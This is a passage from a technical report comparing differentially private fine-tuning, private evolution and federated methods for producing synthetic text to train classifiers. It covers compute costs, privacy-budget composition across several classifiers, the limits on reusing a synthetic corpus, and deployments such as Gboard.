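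In 2026, Liu and colleagues compared DP and ordinary training by fine-tuning Gemma 3 generators with LoRA on TPU v5 chips. The DP runs used about 5.3 times as many accelerator hours. They took 3,000 steps with 512 texts each, while the ordinary runs took 10,000 steps with 32 texts each. DP training therefore processed 4.8 times as many texts, which explains most of the extra time. With efficient software, the large batches seem to add much more computing time than the clipping does.

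Smaller batches reduce computation but leave more noise in the average gradient. Tan and colleagues cut the batch size from 4,096 to 256 for their largest generator, GPT-2 XL. On medical abstracts at ε = 4, this lowered the noise multiplier from 3.01 to 0.63, but the average gradient contained 3.3 times as much noise because the total was divided by a smaller batch. On Yelp, it contained 13 times as much. LoRA saves little computation because training still has to backpropagate through the whole frozen model.

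### Measured costs of the generation methods

In 2024, Xie and colleagues timed two ways of generating 100,000 Yelp reviews with GPT-2 Large at ε = 1, using Nvidia V100 GPUs with 32 GB of memory.

| Step | V100 hours |
|---|---|
| DP fine-tuning of the generator | 1,764 |
| Sampling 100,000 reviews from it | 7 |
| Private evolution, six variations of each text per round | 139 |
| Private evolution, one variation of each text per round | 27 |

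Private evolution was 13 to 66 times faster than DP fine-tuning here, partly because it ran the model in half precision. DP fine-tuning would probably take much less time with current hardware and software.

Private evolution's advantage in computing time shrinks as the corpus grows. After fine-tuning, generating another review takes about a quarter of a second, compared with five seconds for private evolution with six variations. If these rates held, DP fine-tuning would take less computing time overall beyond about 1.3 million reviews. But a private evolution corpus that large would be of little use, since Tan and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off beyond about 10,000 texts.

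With a commercial model, the company pays for each call instead. Xie and colleagues used three variations and ten rounds to generate 2,000 paper reviews with GPT-3.5, which works out to about 60,000 calls. Liu and colleagues used seven variations and ten rounds, so they generated about 70 texts for each one they kept. To limit the cost, they stopped at 20,000 texts, a tenth the size of the real dataset.

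CTCL's private stage fine-tunes its 140-million-parameter generator with DP for 2,000 steps, using batches of 4,096. The public pre-training before it took about 24 hours on 256 TPU-v4 cores, or about 6,100 core-hours, not counting describing the public documents. Neither the pre-training nor the descriptions depend on the private messages, so this public stage has to be done only once.

Private prediction needs no training, but the model has to process every prompt in the batch to produce one token. With batches of 250, generating a text therefore takes roughly 250 times as much computation as ordinary sampling. At the sampling speed in the table, 100,000 texts would take about 1,750 V100 hours, almost the same as DP fine-tuning. The privacy budget usually runs out well before 100,000 texts. According to Tan and colleagues, a reasonable privacy guarantee allows at most about a thousand,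 although a company with a million messages could generate more.

### How many classifiers justify a generator

A rough calculation shows when the synthetic route starts to save computing. Suppose that:

- each classifier is RoBERTa-base, with 125 million parameters;
- training cost is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of texts processed;
- each DP run, for a classifier or a generator, takes 2,000 steps with batches of 4,096, or 8.2 million texts;
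- ordinary training makes five passes over 100,000 synthetic texts, about 6 per cent as much work as a direct DP run;
- sampling adds 0.4 per cent to the cost of fine-tuning the generator, as in the Yelp measurements.

If training one classifier directly with DP-SGD takes 1 unit of compute and the generator takes G units, training n classifiers takes n units directly and about G + 0.06n units using synthetic data.

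| Generator | Cost of the corpus | Synthetic route is cheaper from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large with private evolution, six variations | 0.5 | 1 classifier |
| CTCL, without its public pre-training | 1.1 | 2 classifiers |
| GPT-2 Large with DP fine-tuning | 6.2 | 7 classifiers |
| An 8-billion-parameter model with DP fine-tuning | 64 | 69 classifiers |

These counts are sensitive to the assumptions. If a direct classifier needs only a quarter as many texts, the count for GPT-2 Large rises from 7 to 33. Tuning can lower the counts. If the company tries ten settings for every classifier on either route but trains the generator only once, with settings borrowed from a public dataset, the count falls to 1 for GPT-2 Large and 7 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

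If the company wants classifiers as large as the generator, the synthetic route takes less computing from the second classifier onward. Ponomareva and colleagues add that a production model may be too large for DP training, or its software may not support such training. The company can still train such a model on synthetic text.

### Privacy budget for one, three and ten classifiers

If the company trains ten classifiers directly on the same million messages, each at ε = 4 and δ = 7 × 10⁻⁸, simple addition gives a total ε of 40 and a total δ of 7 × 10⁻⁷.

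A well-known alternative called advanced composition does not help. For k procedures, and with a further allowance δ′ for failure, Ponomareva and colleagues give it as

total ε = √(2k · ln(1/δ′)) · ε + kε(e^ε − 1)

For ten classifiers, each trained at ε = 4, the advanced composition formula gives a total ε of about 2,200 with δ′ = 7 × 10⁻⁸. The formula suits procedures with hundreds or thousands of steps that each use a small ε, so it is a poor fit for ten steps this large.

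The total is much tighter if each training run counts as a single release with Gaussian noise. One classifier at ε = 4 then has a privacy loss of μ = 0.76, and ten have √10 times as much, or 2.4. Xie and colleagues give the matching ε as the solution of

Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ) = δ

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The table keeps the total δ at 7 × 10⁻⁸ in the Gaussian calculations. Its last two columns show what happens if the company instead fixes the total at ε = 4 and divides it equally.

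| Direct classifiers | Total ε, simple sum | Total ε, Gaussian calculation | ε for each if the total is 4 | Noise in each if the total is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1× |
| 3 | 12 | 7.4 | 2.2 | 1.7× |
| 10 | 40 | 15 | 1.15 | 3.2× |

A synthetic corpus generated at ε = 4 stays at ε = 4 in all three cases.

The calculation is only approximate for DP-SGD, which takes many steps on random batches. The company would need to enter every step of every run into a privacy accountant to get an exact total. Tan and colleagues' noise multipliers suggest that dataset size strongly affects how much extra noise a smaller ε requires. On 75,000 medical abstracts, lowering ε from 4 to 1 raised the multiplier from 3.01 to 10.3, a factor of 3.4. On 1.9 million Yelp reviews, it rose only from 0.63 to 0.91. With a million messages, ten classifiers would therefore probably need much less than 3.2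 times the noise.

The loss of accuracy may also be small. When Kurakin and colleagues lowered ε from 3 to 1 for directly trained BERT, accuracy on film reviews fell by about one percentage point. So a company with plenty of data could train several classifiers directly and lose only a little accuracy, but a hospital with a few thousand records probably could not.

If the company knows all its tasks in advance, it can avoid most of this problem by training one model with a separate output for each task. A single DP-SGD run then clips each message's combined gradient and uses the privacy budget once. Because the tasks share one clipping limit, the model may learn some of them less well than if it were trained on each alone. A task added later would need another private run.

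### Limits on reusing the corpus

Training classifiers for new tasks on the synthetic corpus uses no additional privacy budget, but the corpus may lack the labels those tasks need. Xie and colleagues generated Yelp reviews from two labels, star rating and business type, so one corpus could train two classifiers. If the company generates messages by complaint status and product, it cannot directly train an urgency classifier on them.

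The company can have staff label the synthetic messages by hand or use a public model, but a classifier trained on the public model's labels will learn its mistakes. If only staff who know the company can judge urgency, and they have already labelled the real messages, the company could train a labelling model on those messages with DP. That would use more of the privacy budget and remove much of the advantage of reusing the synthetic data.

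New labels also help only if the synthetic corpus contains relevant texts. If 0.3 per cent of real messages concern billing disputes and the generator reproduces that share, a corpus of 100,000 messages will contain about 300 on the subject. If the company still has the generator, it can sample more messages and keep those about billing disputes.

Adding every possible label at the start leaves fewer examples for each combination of labels. Xie and colleagues grouped paper reviews by research area and rating, and dropped combinations with fewer than 50 training reviews. Only 50 strong rejections remained, so they must all have come from the same research area. A generator trained on those reviews has no examples of strong rejections in other areas.

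A synthetic corpus also goes out of date. If the company launches a new product, it has to generate new text from new messages. When the privacy unit is one message, the new messages have their own budget. When the unit is one customer, people who wrote in both periods lose privacy twice, as they would if the company retrained a classifier directly with DP-SGD.

### Data on users' devices

Some companies never collect users' messages and use federated learning instead, in which phones train a small shared model on their own data and send updates to a server that combines them. With DP, noise in the combined updates protects each user. Direct training takes more resources this way than in a data centre because the phones must repeatedly download the model, train it and upload the changes.

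*PrE-Text* (Hou, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) replaced this training with a form of private evolution in which phones vote on synthetic texts. Llama-2-7B, a large language model on the server, then writes up to two million more texts using the winners as examples. The table compares the costs of training DistilGPT2, an 82-million-parameter model, to predict the next word.

| | On-device DP training | PrE-Text |
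|---|---|---|
| Numbers downloaded per round | 82 million | 800,000 |
| Numbers uploaded per round | 82 million | 2,048 |
| Processor time per text | 3 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Rounds | 100 | 11 |

At four bytes per number, a phone that takes part in every round transfers about 66 GB for on-device training and about 75 MB for PrE-Text, including a one-off download of the embedding model. PrE-Text requires more computation on the server.

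PrE-Text also predicted words more accurately than on-device training on all four datasets, by 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points at ε = 1.29. Much of this gain came from the large public model. On short social media posts, training on text that Llama generated from public examples gave 66.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 66.7 for the best on-device method and 68.0 for PrE-Text.

*Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPri, which goes further by fine-tuning the server's language model. The model generates ten texts for each of 1,800 prompts, and phones score how similar each text is to their own data. The server combines the noisy scores and trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring text for each prompt over the one ranked fifth. The next table gives the resources used per round with 1,000 phones, measured on abstracts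 of biology papers. The accuracy figures are for next-word prediction at ε = 1, in runs where every phone took part.

| Method | Numbers downloaded per phone | Numbers uploaded per phone | GPU seconds per phone | GPU seconds on the server | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-device DP training | 82 million | 82 million | 4.8 | Negligible | 61.7 |
| Private evolution | 700,000 | 1,800 | 0.0027 | 326 | 66.3 |
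| POPri | 7 million | 18,000 | 0.01 | 13,548 | 68.6 |

POPri reduces computing on the phones but increases the total. On-device training uses 4,800 GPU seconds per round across 1,000 phones, while POPri uses nearly three times as much, almost all of it on the server. Private evolution uses less than a tenth as much as on-device training.

The untrained DistilGPT2 scored 60.6 per cent. The experiment did not include a DistilGPT2 trained on the language model's text without feedback from phones, so the accuracy figures don't show how much of POPri's lead came from private data. Neither federated study tested classification. A small classifier with a pre-trained encoder may need fewer rounds of on-device training than a next-word model, which would narrow the difference in resources between the two routes.

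### Documented deployments

Direct DP training has a longer record of use in products. Ponomareva and colleagues report that companies have used DP-trained models in large-scale production, citing Google's work on its phone keyboard, Gboard. They say DP synthetic data is not yet widely adopted. Yue and colleagues used real Microsoft feedback in an experiment, but did not report a product that used the resulting classifiers.

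Google has also used synthetic text for Gboard, according to Hou, Wang and colleagues. It prompted a language model to imagine a user of a certain age and gender and write chat messages, then used the messages to pre-train the keyboard's model before private training on phones. The prompts relied on general knowledge about users, not private records, so this stage used none of the privacy budget.
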